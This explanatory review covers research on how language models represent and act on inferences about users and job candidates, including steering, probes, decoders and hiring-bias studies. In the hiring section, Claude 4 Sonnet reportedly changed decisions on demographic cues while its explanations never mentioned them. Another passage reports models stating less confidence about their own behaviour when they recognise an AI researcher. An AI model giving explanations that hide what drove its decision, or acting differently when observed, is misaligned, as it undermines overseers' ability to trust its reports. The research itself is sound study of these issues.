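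The distinction matters because the largest effects came at high strengths. Yan and colleagues tested three models on three pairs of attributes, targeting each attribute in turn, which gave 18 settings. For each setting, they reported the strength that most reduced films labelled for the target attribute. The reduction was significant in seven settings. The last column shows the accompanying change in films labelled for the other attribute.

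| Model | Cues present | Target | Change at strength 1 | Best strength | Change at best strength | Change in other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Race, gender | Race | −0.017 | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Mistral | Race, gender | Gender | −0.009 | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Mistral | Gender, age | Gender | −0.005 | 5 | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Mistral | Gender, age | Age | −0.011 | 5 | −0.024 | +0.027 |
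| Qwen3-8B | Race, gender | Race | −0.019 | 5 | −0.092 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Race, age | Race | −0.059 | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender, age | Gender | +0.018 | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 |

In the first three rows, the other attribute's films stayed almost unchanged. The clearest success is Mistral with race and gender cues, where targeting gender removed 0.169 of the list, or about 0.85 of a film, and left race-labelled films almost unchanged. At strength 1, however, the reduction was only about 0.05 of a film. None of the three selective results was significant at strength 1, so they show that a reversal can be selective, but not that a removal can. The Llama result is also small, and a *p*-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence when the strength is chosen as the best of several.

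Qwen3-8B had the largest effect at strength 1, about 0.3 of a film for race when age cues were also present, but its interventions were the least selective. At strength 4, targeting race removed about 0.65 race-labelled films and 0.52 age-labelled ones. When Yan and colleagues targeted gender in conversations with gender and age cues, the number of age-labelled films fell four times as much as the number of gender-labelled ones. They suggest that the model may have a shared axis of identity, and that the directions for different attributes overlap.

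Overlap between the average directions can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had already removed the other attribute's component from $\hat v$. Later layers may still combine the two directions, or the contrasts in individual dialogues may overlap in ways that don't appear in the averages. The choice of direction also mattered. A direction from conversations in which users stated their age reduced Qwen's age-labelled films by 0.155 at strength 5, while the direction from implicit cues did not reduce them.

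### Comparisons with prompts and random changes

An intervention this strong might change the recommendations whatever its direction. The first control removed the activation's component along a random direction of length 1. This was a weak test, because that component is typically tiny and removing it does almost nothing. A stricter control changed the activations by the same amount as the real intervention, but in a random direction. At strength 1 on Qwen3-8B, with race and age cues, the real intervention reduced race-labelled films by 0.060, while the random one increased them by 0.009. At strength 5, the random change also altered the content of the recommendations, but did not reproduce the fall in race-labelled films.

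The researchers also compared their intervention with a prompt that told the model to ignore demographics. They measured how far each moved the semantic content away from what the target cue alone would produce. The intervention matched or beat the prompt in 16 of the 18 settings, and outperformed it by a factor of up to 9.2 on Qwen3-8B. On Mistral, the prompt sometimes moved the recommendations towards the cue.

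Semantic distance favors the stronger intervention here, because almost any change to the list counts as a success. Targeting race on Mistral produced some of the largest shifts in semantic content, yet the share of race-labelled films did not fall. The film labels also give a different result for Llama. Asking the model to ignore gender or age reduced the share of films with those labels by 0.054 to 0.076 in all four settings that targeted those attributes, while editing its activations reduced it in none.

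General ability declined only slightly. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at strength 1 and 2.8 at strength 5. The recommendations changed much more. They shared 76% to 89% of their content with the original lists at strength 1, but only 39% to 59% at strength 5. No users rated the new lists, so their quality is unknown. Yan and colleagues point out that some adaptation is useful, such as suggesting suitable films to a child, and that suppressing the age direction could remove it.

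They tested interventions only on film recommendations from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not check whether a probe could still recover the attribute afterwards. They suggest closed-form linear erasure as a stronger method to try. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and labelled the films, so its stereotypes may have influenced both.

The cues also introduce topics. A model may recommend more films about Black families to a user who mentions Kwanzaa because it has inferred that the user is Black, or because it is continuing with a related topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations, and they do not claim that the models infer an identity before making recommendations.

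## Telling user identity from conversation topic

Identity and topic are also hard to tell apart in real conversations, because people of different ages and backgrounds tend to ask chatbots about different things. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti et al., 2026) uses conversations written by real people to compare how well topic and identity predict the advice a model gives next.

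### Someone else's conversation, then a question

The design comes from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), which placed a recorded conversation before an unrelated question, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. Kearney and colleagues wrote the questions so that the answer should not depend on who is asking, but Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered some groups of users differently. They attributed this to hidden inferences about identity. Their statistical models controlled for the instruction participants received (to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked), but not for the topic they actually discussed.

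Neplenbroek and colleagues took 50 questions from each of that study's five domains: government benefits, medical advice, legal rights, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The salary questions take a dollar figure as an answer, and the rest take a yes or no. The conversations came from two collections in which participants had described themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second collection, in which many people respond to the same opening prompt and then write the later turns themselves.

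| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,011 | 26,521 in English |
| Participants | 1,500 from 75 countries | 1,220 from India and the US |
| Opening prompt | Written by the participant | One of 560 set prompts in 75% of conversations |
| Topic labels | 22 clusters, covering 70% of conversations | The set prompts |
| Attributes | 11, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region | Age, gender, ethnicity, education and political stance |

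Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered every question after every conversation. Each conversation got one score per domain, the average of its 50 answers there. A one-way analysis of variance tested whether the groups' average scores differed more than chance would explain, with a threshold of $p < 0.01$.

### Small gaps between groups

Of 240 comparisons, 136 were significant (55 for Qwen, 45 for Llama and 36 for Gemma), but the gaps were small. Where salaries differed significantly, the two most different groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. For the yes-or-no domains, the average gap ranged from 0.66 percentage points for legal questions to 2.22 for benefits. The largest single gap was 4.86 points, or about 2.4 questions out of 50.

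Individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000 or 50 percentage points, but those are extremes. A fairer comparison for the $342 is the average difference between two users who discuss different topics, which was about $1,680 for Gemma.

The test probably overstates statistical significance because it treats conversations as independent. Each participant contributed about five conversations to PRISM and 22 to the Community Alignment sample, so a few people's habits can look like a group trait. The direction of the age gap in salary recommendations is also uncertain. Kearney and colleagues found lower recommendations for older users, but Neplenbroek and colleagues, who tested different models, found slightly lower ones for younger users.

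### How well models recognized their users

If inferred identity causes these gaps, the models should be able to infer it. Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of Kimi K2.6, a larger model, and asked it to assign each PRISM user to one group per attribute. They scored it by micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every user receives exactly one label.

| Attribute | Kimi | Always guessing the largest group | Random guessing |
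|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi beat the largest-group baseline only for gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. It could still have had information about the other attributes, because useful guesses about minority groups can lower overall accuracy.

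Linear probes on Llama and Gemma recovered a little information about user identity. Macro-averaged F1, which counts every group equally, peaked at around 0.4 with all groups included. It peaked at around 0.7 with two groups of equal size, often contrasting ones such as ages 18–24 and 55 or over, where guessing would give about 0.5. TalkTuner's probes had exceeded 90% on synthetic conversations. Even these weaker scores have not been compared with the wording baseline that Garg recommends, and on PRISM a probe could also gain accuracy by detecting a topic that young people favor.

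Longer chat histories reveal more about a user's identity. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B inferred users' country, gender and age bracket from their chat logs with F1 scores of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.51, respectively. The reasons it generated relied heavily on stereotypes, such as associating technical topics with men, and it misclassified half of the women as men.

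### Topic as a predictor of advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues next fitted regressions that predicted each conversation's score from the user's attributes, the topic, and measures of emotion, politeness, readability, vocabulary and length. Their main method, ElasticNet, chooses coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

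The two penalties shrink the coefficients, which helps when many features overlap.

Topics had the largest coefficients in every Community Alignment regression. The regression for the salaries Llama recommended accounted for 77.5% of the variance. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about tight budgets or job searches lowered it. Some topics had opposite effects on different models. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal answers favored the user more and Qwen's less.

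The coefficients somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The largest topic coefficient for Gemma's salaries, $4,617, is presumably the effect of switching to that topic, so it isn't comparable to the coefficients for readability or politeness, which are per standard deviation. If it were also per standard deviation, switching to the topic, which appears in under 1% of conversations, would have to change salaries by nearly $50,000. The results on PRISM, which has coarser topics, are also less uniform. Topics had almost no weight in the ElasticNet model for Qwen's political answers. In a second, ordinary linear regression, the largest demographic coefficient exceeded the largest topic coefficient in four of fifteen cases.

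A simpler comparison avoids coefficients altogether. For pairs of PRISM users, the researchers calculated the average absolute difference in Gemma's recommended salary.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. Topic showed the same pattern in all three models and all five domains. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the 22 topic clusters account for about a fifth of the variance in salaries, so most of the variation comes from something else in the conversations.

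The $4 and $25 are differences in the average distance between pairs, not gaps between groups. Individuals vary so much that moving one group's average by $342 would increase the average distance by only about $22. The table therefore shows that identity predicts little about an individual's answer, but the groups' averages could still differ by several hundred dollars.

### Three paths from identity to the answer

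Explaining why conversations differ is a separate task from explaining why groups differ. Identity could affect the answer along three paths:

- identity → topic → answer
- identity → wording → answer
- identity → topic or wording → the model's inference about the user → answer

In a measurement of the total gap between groups, topic is a *mediator*, a step through which identity has its effect. But topic is a *confounder* in a test of whether the model's inference about the user changes its answer. Topic can influence both the inference and the answer, so the two may be correlated even if the inference has no effect.

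Comparing users within a topic prevents differences in topic from causing a gap between their representations, as far as the topic labels are precise. Any remaining gap could come from the users' wording or from what the model infers about them. The comparison can also introduce a bias. If people discuss job searches either because they are young or because they have been laid off, the older users in those conversations are more likely than the younger ones to have been laid off, and the model may respond to that instead of to their age.

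Assigning topics avoids this bias because participants do not choose them. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that the preset prompts in Community Alignment were randomly assigned, so the regressions on that collection are good evidence that the opening prompt itself changes the advice.

Tonneau and colleagues used the same collection to match topics, building sets of conversations that began with the same prompt but came from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The changes for Black and White users were very similar both in these conversations and in unmatched ones from PRISM, so the similarity did not depend on matching the topic.

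A *crossed* design varies topic and identity separately, which shows the effect of each and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Identity cues that don't also introduce a topic are hard to find, and the foods and hobbies in the film study did introduce one. Voice is one candidate. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models adapted little to a speaker's age or gender when only the voice revealed it, and mostly kept the preferences they showed with text. They adapted readily when the input stated the speaker's gender.

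None of these comparisons separates the effect of wording from the effect of inferring who the user is. Tonneau and colleagues provide some evidence by asking models to name the user's race. Given conversation histories from Black users, the models identified them as Black less than 2% of the time. Inference may still matter when it occurs. Across all types of cue, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it had labelled the user Black instead of White, whereas the race that the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only $238. This is a correlation, and much of it may reflect prompts that stated the user's race. In OLMo 2, African-American English changed the advice although the model never labelled its users Black, which suggests that wording can have an effect even when the model doesn't infer race. However, a forced label would miss a smaller shift in the model's estimate of the user's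 race.

### A four-cell example

The following numbers are invented. A model recommends these average salaries to younger and older users after conversations on two topics.

| | Job search | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Younger users | $69,900 | $70,900 |
| Older users | $70,000 | $71,000 |

Within each topic, younger users receive $100 less. Within each age group, a job-search conversation lowers the recommendation by $1,000. Now suppose that 60% of younger users and 20% of older users discuss job searches. The group averages are

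$$\text{younger: } 0.6(69{,}900) + 0.4(70{,}900) = 70{,}300,$$
$$\text{older: } 0.2(70{,}000) + 0.8(71{,}000) = 70{,}800.$$

The total gap is $500. Of this, $(0.6 - 0.2) \times 1{,}000 = 400$ dollars come from the difference in topics and $100 from everything else. If a researcher assigned the topics at random, the gap would fall to $100.

If younger users received $70,700 after travel conversations, the age gap would be $100 for one topic and $300 for the other. Age and topic would then interact, so the gap left after equalizing topics would depend on the mix of topics the researcher chose. The two-by-two comparison of PRISM users cannot detect this interaction because it averages absolute differences, which discards their direction.

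Topic can have a large effect without explaining a gap between groups. If both age groups in the example discussed job searches equally often, topic would still change salaries by $1,000 but would contribute nothing to the gap.

Neplenbroek and colleagues find that topics vary with identity in PRISM. Job searches are more common among younger, non-white and unmarried users. Users in Europe and the Americas more often discuss pets, a topic that makes the models recommend a doctor more often. To estimate how much this matters, they ran the regressions with and without topic. Adding topic reduced the demographic coefficients by 15.1% on average.

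That figure is weak evidence that identity affects advice through topic. The average reduction was 21.5% on Community Alignment, where most participants were assigned an opening prompt, but only 8.7% on PRISM, where they chose their own subjects. If identity affected advice through the topics people choose, PRISM should show the larger reduction, although its coarse clusters may hide some of it. Adding hundreds of topic features can also change how strongly ElasticNet shrinks all the other coefficients. The share of group differences that were significant was also similar, at 56.4% for PRISM and 57.3% for Community Alignment, though Community Alignment's larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. The study provides strong evidence that topic changes advice, but how much of the gap between groups topic explains is still unclear. Recalculating each gap with the same mix of topics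 for every group would test this more directly.

### Whether an effect through topic counts

The $400 in the example may well count in an audit of unequal outcomes. Younger users do receive lower recommendations, and a user who relies on the advice loses the same amount whether the model reacted to her age or to her job search. Reporting only the $100 would hide most of the disparity. Whether the disparity is unfair depends on whether the topic is relevant. An earlier discussion of a user's qualifications could reasonably affect a salary estimate, but a holiday plan should not affect it when the question already gives the job's requirements and location.

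The $400 gap doesn't support a claim about an internal user model without further evidence. A network that encoded nothing about age could produce the gap by continuing in the register of a conversation about money worries. In that case, a steering vector for age might leave the gap unchanged.

But poor recovery of users' real attributes does not rule out a user model, because the model may represent the user incorrectly. For example, a participant assigned a prompt about luxury travel may not be rich, but the model may treat them as rich and suggest a higher salary. Probes trained on participants' true age or education would miss this, and neither collection lists income as an attribute. A researcher could test whether the user model causes the higher salary by measuring whether the luxury prompt shifts the model's representation of wealth, then holding that representation fixed with an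 interchange intervention. If the salary effect disappeared, the user model would have mediated it.

The distinction also affects the remedy. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried a system prompt that told Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases from user characteristics and to be fair to every group. The number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 on political questions, but only from 15 to 14 on benefits questions, and it stayed at 18 on salary questions. The average salary gap was $334 without the prompt and $336 with it. This could mean that the models cannot follow such an instruction, or that the instruction targets the wrong cause. In either case, asking the salary question in a fresh conversation would remove the influence of the earlier topic, but it would also remove any relevant context.

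## A compact vector for the model's beliefs about its user

A probe trained on people's true attributes will miss anything the model has wrongly inferred about them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore asked the language model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its answers as labels for its beliefs, whether or not they were correct. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation (BSD), compresses the activation at the end of a conversation into a vector of 128 numbers. Given this vector, a second copy of the model that has not received the conversation should produce the same answers. A researcher can read the vector with a probe, or edit it and add it back to the activations.

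### From a conversation to a vector

The researchers chose 13 attributes, each with two to six possible values. Five were demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight described the user's attitude and manner, including trust in AI, emotional state, preferred kind of evidence, and whether their intent was benign or adversarial.

For each conversation $c$ and attribute $a$, the model answered a question about the attribute in at least four layouts. The wording varied, and the options rotated so that every value appeared under every letter, which cancels a general preference for the letter A. The belief $b_a(c)$ is the average of the model's answer probabilities over the layouts, for example 60% low income, 30% middle and 10% high. On average, 72% to 78% of the layouts produced the most common answer, depending on the model. Random guessing would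 reach about 58%, because some answer is always the most common, so the answers are less stable than these percentages suggest.

BSD takes the activation $h(c)$ at one layer, on the last token of the conversation, and compresses it with a *read map* $A$:

$$v_{\text{user}}(c) = A\,h(c), \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{128 \times d}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, this is a 32-fold reduction. The second copy of the model receives only a question about the user, so without help it could give only a default answer. A *write map* $B$ adds the vector to its activation $h_q$ at the same layer:

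$$\tilde h_q = h_q + B\,v_{\text{user}}(c), \qquad B^\top B = I.$$

The condition on $B$ means that writing a vector into the activation space preserves its length. If $\hat b_a(c)$ is the distribution of the second copy's answers, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(b_a(c)\,\big\|\,\hat b_a(c)\right)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match. Training changes only the maps $A$ and $B$, not the two copies of the model. Suppose that after a conversation about discount coupons, the model gives "low income" a probability of 60%, while the copy without the conversation gives it 20%. Training adjusts the maps so that the vector moves the copy's answer towards 60%. The same vector has to work for all 13 questions, because $A$ computes it before any question is asked.

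The vector has enough dimensions to represent the attributes separately. The 13 attributes have 44 values in all, so storing a separate belief about each attribute takes $44 - 13 = 31$ dimensions. But BSD's loss does not encourage this separation because, unlike MDAS, it has no penalty for disturbing other attributes.

Holmov and colleagues trained the maps for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat and 31,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which they added because hostile or manipulative users are rare in ordinary chats.

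### Reading and steering

To test reading, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the model's top answer about each attribute, once from the user vector and once from the full activation. To test steering, they averaged the user vectors of the conversations in two classes, such as those the model took to come from men and from women, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\Delta v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}.$$

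They scaled the difference to length 1 and added $\alpha B\,\Delta v$ to the activations. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair, and measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers about the attribute that changed. They compared the result with those from the same kind of difference computed from full activations and from random vectors of equal length. For each method, they reported the strength that worked best without making too many answers unreadable.

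| Model | Macro-F1, full activation | Macro-F1, user vector | Flip rate, full activation | Flip rate, user vector | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 21% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38% | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21% | 44% | 15% |

The compression reduced reading accuracy only slightly. Probes given random vectors scored 0.32, but random vectors are a much weaker baseline than the word-count classifiers Garg recommends.

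The gain in steering is large on Llama and moderate on the other two models. It depends on where the vector enters the activation space as well as on what it contains. Replacing $B$ with a random map of the same shape weakened steering for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen.

However, the comparison of 78% with 21% gives BSD an advantage. Its maps were trained to change the answers to these same questions, whereas the direction from the full activation was simply a difference of averages. DAS had a similar advantage on RAVEL. A fairer comparison would use a direction in the full activation that was also trained on the questions. The 21% result also does not show that steering without compression is generally weak, because this experiment intervened at one layer and TalkTuner intervened at ten. The choice of layer did not favor BSD, though, because the researchers picked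 it by how well the full activation could be read and steered.

A flip can also be a small change. The test allowed conversations in which the model's top two options were only 5 percentage points apart, and the average shift in probability on Llama was 0.31. Some attributes were much easier to flip than others. Trust in AI and tolerance of its errors flipped in 86% to 100% of cases on all three models, but continent flipped in only 18% on Qwen and 32% on OLMo. Outside the multiple-choice format, the researchers measured only refusal under steering. For other open-ended answers they give a few examples, such as a story whose protagonist changed and a different film recommendation.

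### Leakage into the other twelve attributes

Holmov and colleagues also measured how the edits on Llama affected the 12 attributes they were not trying to change. Answers about these attributes flipped 37% of the time on average, so a single edit changed more than four of them ($12 \times 0.37 \approx 4.4$). The edits changed the target attribute more often than the others, but they were far from isolated. In RAVEL's terms, they had a Cause of roughly 0.78 and an Iso of roughly 0.63, which gives a Disentangle score of about 0.71. An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5.

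The 13% random baseline can't be subtracted from the 37%, because it measures how often a random vector flipped the answer about the *steered* attribute, and the researchers give no such figure for the other 12. They also chose test conversations in which the model clearly favored one answer for the steered attribute, and describe no such filter for the others. Answers flip easily when the top options are nearly tied, so a random vector might well change the answers about the other attributes more than 13% of the time. Asking all 13 questions after each random intervention would measure how often this happens.

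Some of the flips are presumably legitimate inferences, as when a change in education changes the most likely income. But a change in gender is no similar reason to change the model's belief about which continent the user lives on. The 37% average combines all such pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the leakage is reasonable. It would help to compare the effect of each edit with the effect of stating the same fact in a prompt. The researchers already had prompts for this from a different experiment, in which they paired prompts containing sentences such as "I don't have much money" with the same prompts without those sentences.

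The way they built the steering vectors probably added to the problem. Suppose that education and income have perpendicular directions $u$ and $w$ in the user vector, that each reading is $+1$ or $-1$, and that the signs match in 80% of conversations. Among conversations with the higher education reading, the average income reading is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and among the rest it is $-0.6$. The difference of averages is then

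$$\Delta v = 2u + 1.2w.$$

Steering education along this vector also raises the income reading, even though education and income have separate directions. Averaging only over conversations with the same income reading would give $2u$ and remove this side effect. The 37% figure therefore applies only to these particular vectors, and better ones might have smaller side effects with the same 128 dimensions.

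### One axis or several

Part of the leakage may come from four attributes that share a direction. In all three models, the vectors for making the user seem benign, trusting of AI, tolerant of its errors and conversational instead of hostile were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.91, so steering one would be expected to change the other three. If it always did, it would flip three of the 12 remaining attributes, or 25%. But only four of the 13 attributes belong to this group, so the effect would add only about 8 percentage points to an average that weights the attributes equally. Most of the 37% must have other sources, possibly including attributes outside the group, such as anger, that push the model along the same axis.

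Holmov and colleagues interpret the shared axis as a way the models organize users, but the training data could also explain it. More than half the conversations were adversarial prompts, and a model might describe their writers as hostile, skeptical, intolerant of errors and ill-intentioned all at once. The four vectors, each a difference of averages, would then point mainly from one collection of conversations to the other. Recomputing them from WildChat alone would show whether the shared axis remains.

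*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and each of these into narrower categories. It reports that the personas occupy several coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than one generic user direction, and that interventions along directions in these subspaces changed the profile the model inferred. This is compatible with the shared axis in BSD, since hostility, distrust and bad intent could lie close together while expertise or sadness lies elsewhere. However, having several subspaces does not guarantee that they are isolated from each other. Both papers also report that the model's beliefs about its user affect how often it refuses requests.

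### Stated facts and natural conversations

Most earlier experiments on user attributes used cues that researchers had written. To test whether such cues produce the same representations as real conversations, Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 prompts similar to Neplenbroek and colleagues' introductions. Each prompt contained a greeting, a statement about the user, and then one of 100 unrelated tasks.

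On Llama, a probe trained on these prompts scored a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.39 on Qwen and from 0.98 to 0.40 on OLMo. Probes trained on full activations from natural conversations transferred better, scoring 0.72 on the explicit prompts for Llama, 0.58 for Qwen and 0.65 for OLMo.

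Holmov and colleagues conclude that explicit statements and natural conversations can lead to substantially different representations of the user. The drop is too large to dismiss, but it has at least two other possible causes. Each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings, and the test prompts reused them with new tasks, so the probe may have scored 0.99 mostly by recognizing those phrasings. The labels also changed. In the explicit prompts, the correct answer was what the user had stated, while in the natural conversations it was what the model answered when asked. A probe could correctly identify a user as poor and be marked wrong because the model answered "middle income". Scoring both sets against the model's own answers would separate the effect of changing the labels from the effect of changing the text.

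### Similar geometry in different models

The user vectors are mostly similar. Their average cosine with the mean vector was about 0.9 in each model, which leaves roughly 20% of their squared length for differences between users. The probes decode the mean vector as a benign, emotionally neutral, apolitical European man with a middle income, although the models were confident only about "benign". The researchers think this default reflects the conversations in their data.

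They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the differences between users across models. This measure is 1 if shifting, rotating and rescaling one set of vectors turns it into the other. It averaged 0.75 for the three pairs of models, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the conversations. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because all three sets of vectors came from the same conversations and the same 13 questions. For eight of the attributes, all three models had the same most common answer. The contrast between ordinary chats and adversarial prompts could also raise the score, since CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most.

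A second test used only cases in which two models held different beliefs about the same user. The researchers found the rotation that best aligned the class averages of one model with those of the other, then applied it to individual vectors from the first model. The second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vectors in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation. A rotation preserves angles and relative distances, so the classes must be arranged in partly similar ways in different models. The researchers did not write the rotated vectors into the second model, so the test does not show whether the transferred beliefs would change its answers.

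### Answers and behavior

BSD learns a model's answers to questions about the user, which may differ from what guides its other replies. The questions offer no "don't know" option, so a model with no evidence about a user's continent still has to divide its probability among six, and BSD learns the result as a belief. A model may also fail to name an attribute that a probe can read, as Gemma did with socioeconomic status in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. The flip rates do not reveal these gaps, because they come from the same questions.

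The list of attributes is another limitation. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* that models can report less confidence about their own behavior when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher, and none of the 13 questions would reveal this.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) instead defined a model's beliefs about its user by the model's behavior. The researchers continued the conversation with a request whose answer depends on the attribute and inferred the belief from the reply. For instance, if a model is asked where to renew a driver's license and suggests an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan. GPT-4.1-mini judged which value of the attribute each reply assumed, and the averaged judgments formed the *revealed belief*.

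This measure has biases. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the earlier conversation. For the real conversations in PRISM, they found only two requests that worked, one for an invented encyclopedia entry and one for an invented obituary, and only for gender on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They kept the conversations in which both resulting texts indicated the same gender.

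### Decoders that answer open questions

Choi and colleagues read beliefs from activations using LatentQA, a method that trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. The model that answers the questions, called the decoder, began as a copy of the model under study. Its input was a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. They replaced the placeholders' activations with those recorded from the original conversation, and trained the decoder to give the answer that matched the model's behavior.

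The training data, SynthSys, covered 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each system prompt revealed one fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, and the user then asked a question to which that fact was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the reply revealed the intended value more strongly than a reply generated without the system prompt. This left about 79,000 examples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 110,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The decoder received activations only from the user's question. The question about calories doesn't reveal how often the user exercises, so the decoder could succeed only if the model had carried information forward from the system prompt. The decoder might still be picking up traces of the prompt's wording rather than a belief the model formed from it.

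Decoders could still read six attributes that were left out of their training, which a separate probe for each attribute cannot do. On PRISM, the smaller model's decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, versus 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders.

Direct multiple-choice questions, the basis of BSD, often did well on the smaller model, which is some support for using them on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did badly on gender with the larger model, whose multiple-choice answers were right for 6% of PRISM users and free-form answers for 26%. The decoder was right for 47%, which is no better than always naming the largest group, about half of PRISM's users. But a score of 6% on a three-way choice means the model consistently picked an option that is rarely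 correct, probably "non-binary", and BSD would have learned that evasive answer as the model's belief.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information their decoders read. They changed the activations in small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and then let the model continue from the altered activations. When the decoder was connected to every layer, the model's behavior usually changed too. A decoder that read only the middle layer was about as accurate, but changing its answer in this way affected the model's behavior much less.

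In the second check, the researchers chose which neurons to edit using circuit analysis, which traces how individual neurons contribute to an output, instead of the decoder. They picked 14 neurons associated with France, 26 with India and 8 with South Korea. As they strengthened each set, the model increasingly treated the user as coming from that country. Both kinds of decoder tracked the change reasonably closely, though neither had trained on such interventions. This is better evidence than steering through the decoder, because the edits were not designed to produce a particular decoder output.

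Two other projects develop the approach. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* answer arbitrary questions about activations, such as which secret word a model has learned to hint at but never state.

Researchers can ask this kind of decoder about attributes that nobody listed in advance, but it does not identify which part of the activation represents each one. Choi and colleagues scored their interventions only on the attribute they meant to change. An edit that made the model believe the user was Lebanese could also have changed its beliefs about the user's religion or income. Researchers could use the same decoder to check for such changes.

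## Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

When a recruiter asks a model to screen résumés, the recruiter is the user, but the race and gender that may sway the answer are the job candidate's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to stop models from using these two attributes by editing the models' activations. The editing methods are the same whether the model is representing the user or someone described in the prompt. Hiring decisions are convenient to study because an experimenter can change only the name on a résumé and see whether the answer changes.

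### Realistic prompts bring the bias back

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks first confirmed this. They gave real résumés of IT workers names and pronouns that signaled a Black or White man or woman, added one of four anti-bias instructions, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. In four open models, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

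The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning first, but came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap was 12 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so gaps in current models may differ in size.

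Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting those passages made little difference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and never mentioned race or gender in its explanations. It accepted "Tamika Williams" for her technical fundamentals and leadership, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

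### Editing the activations

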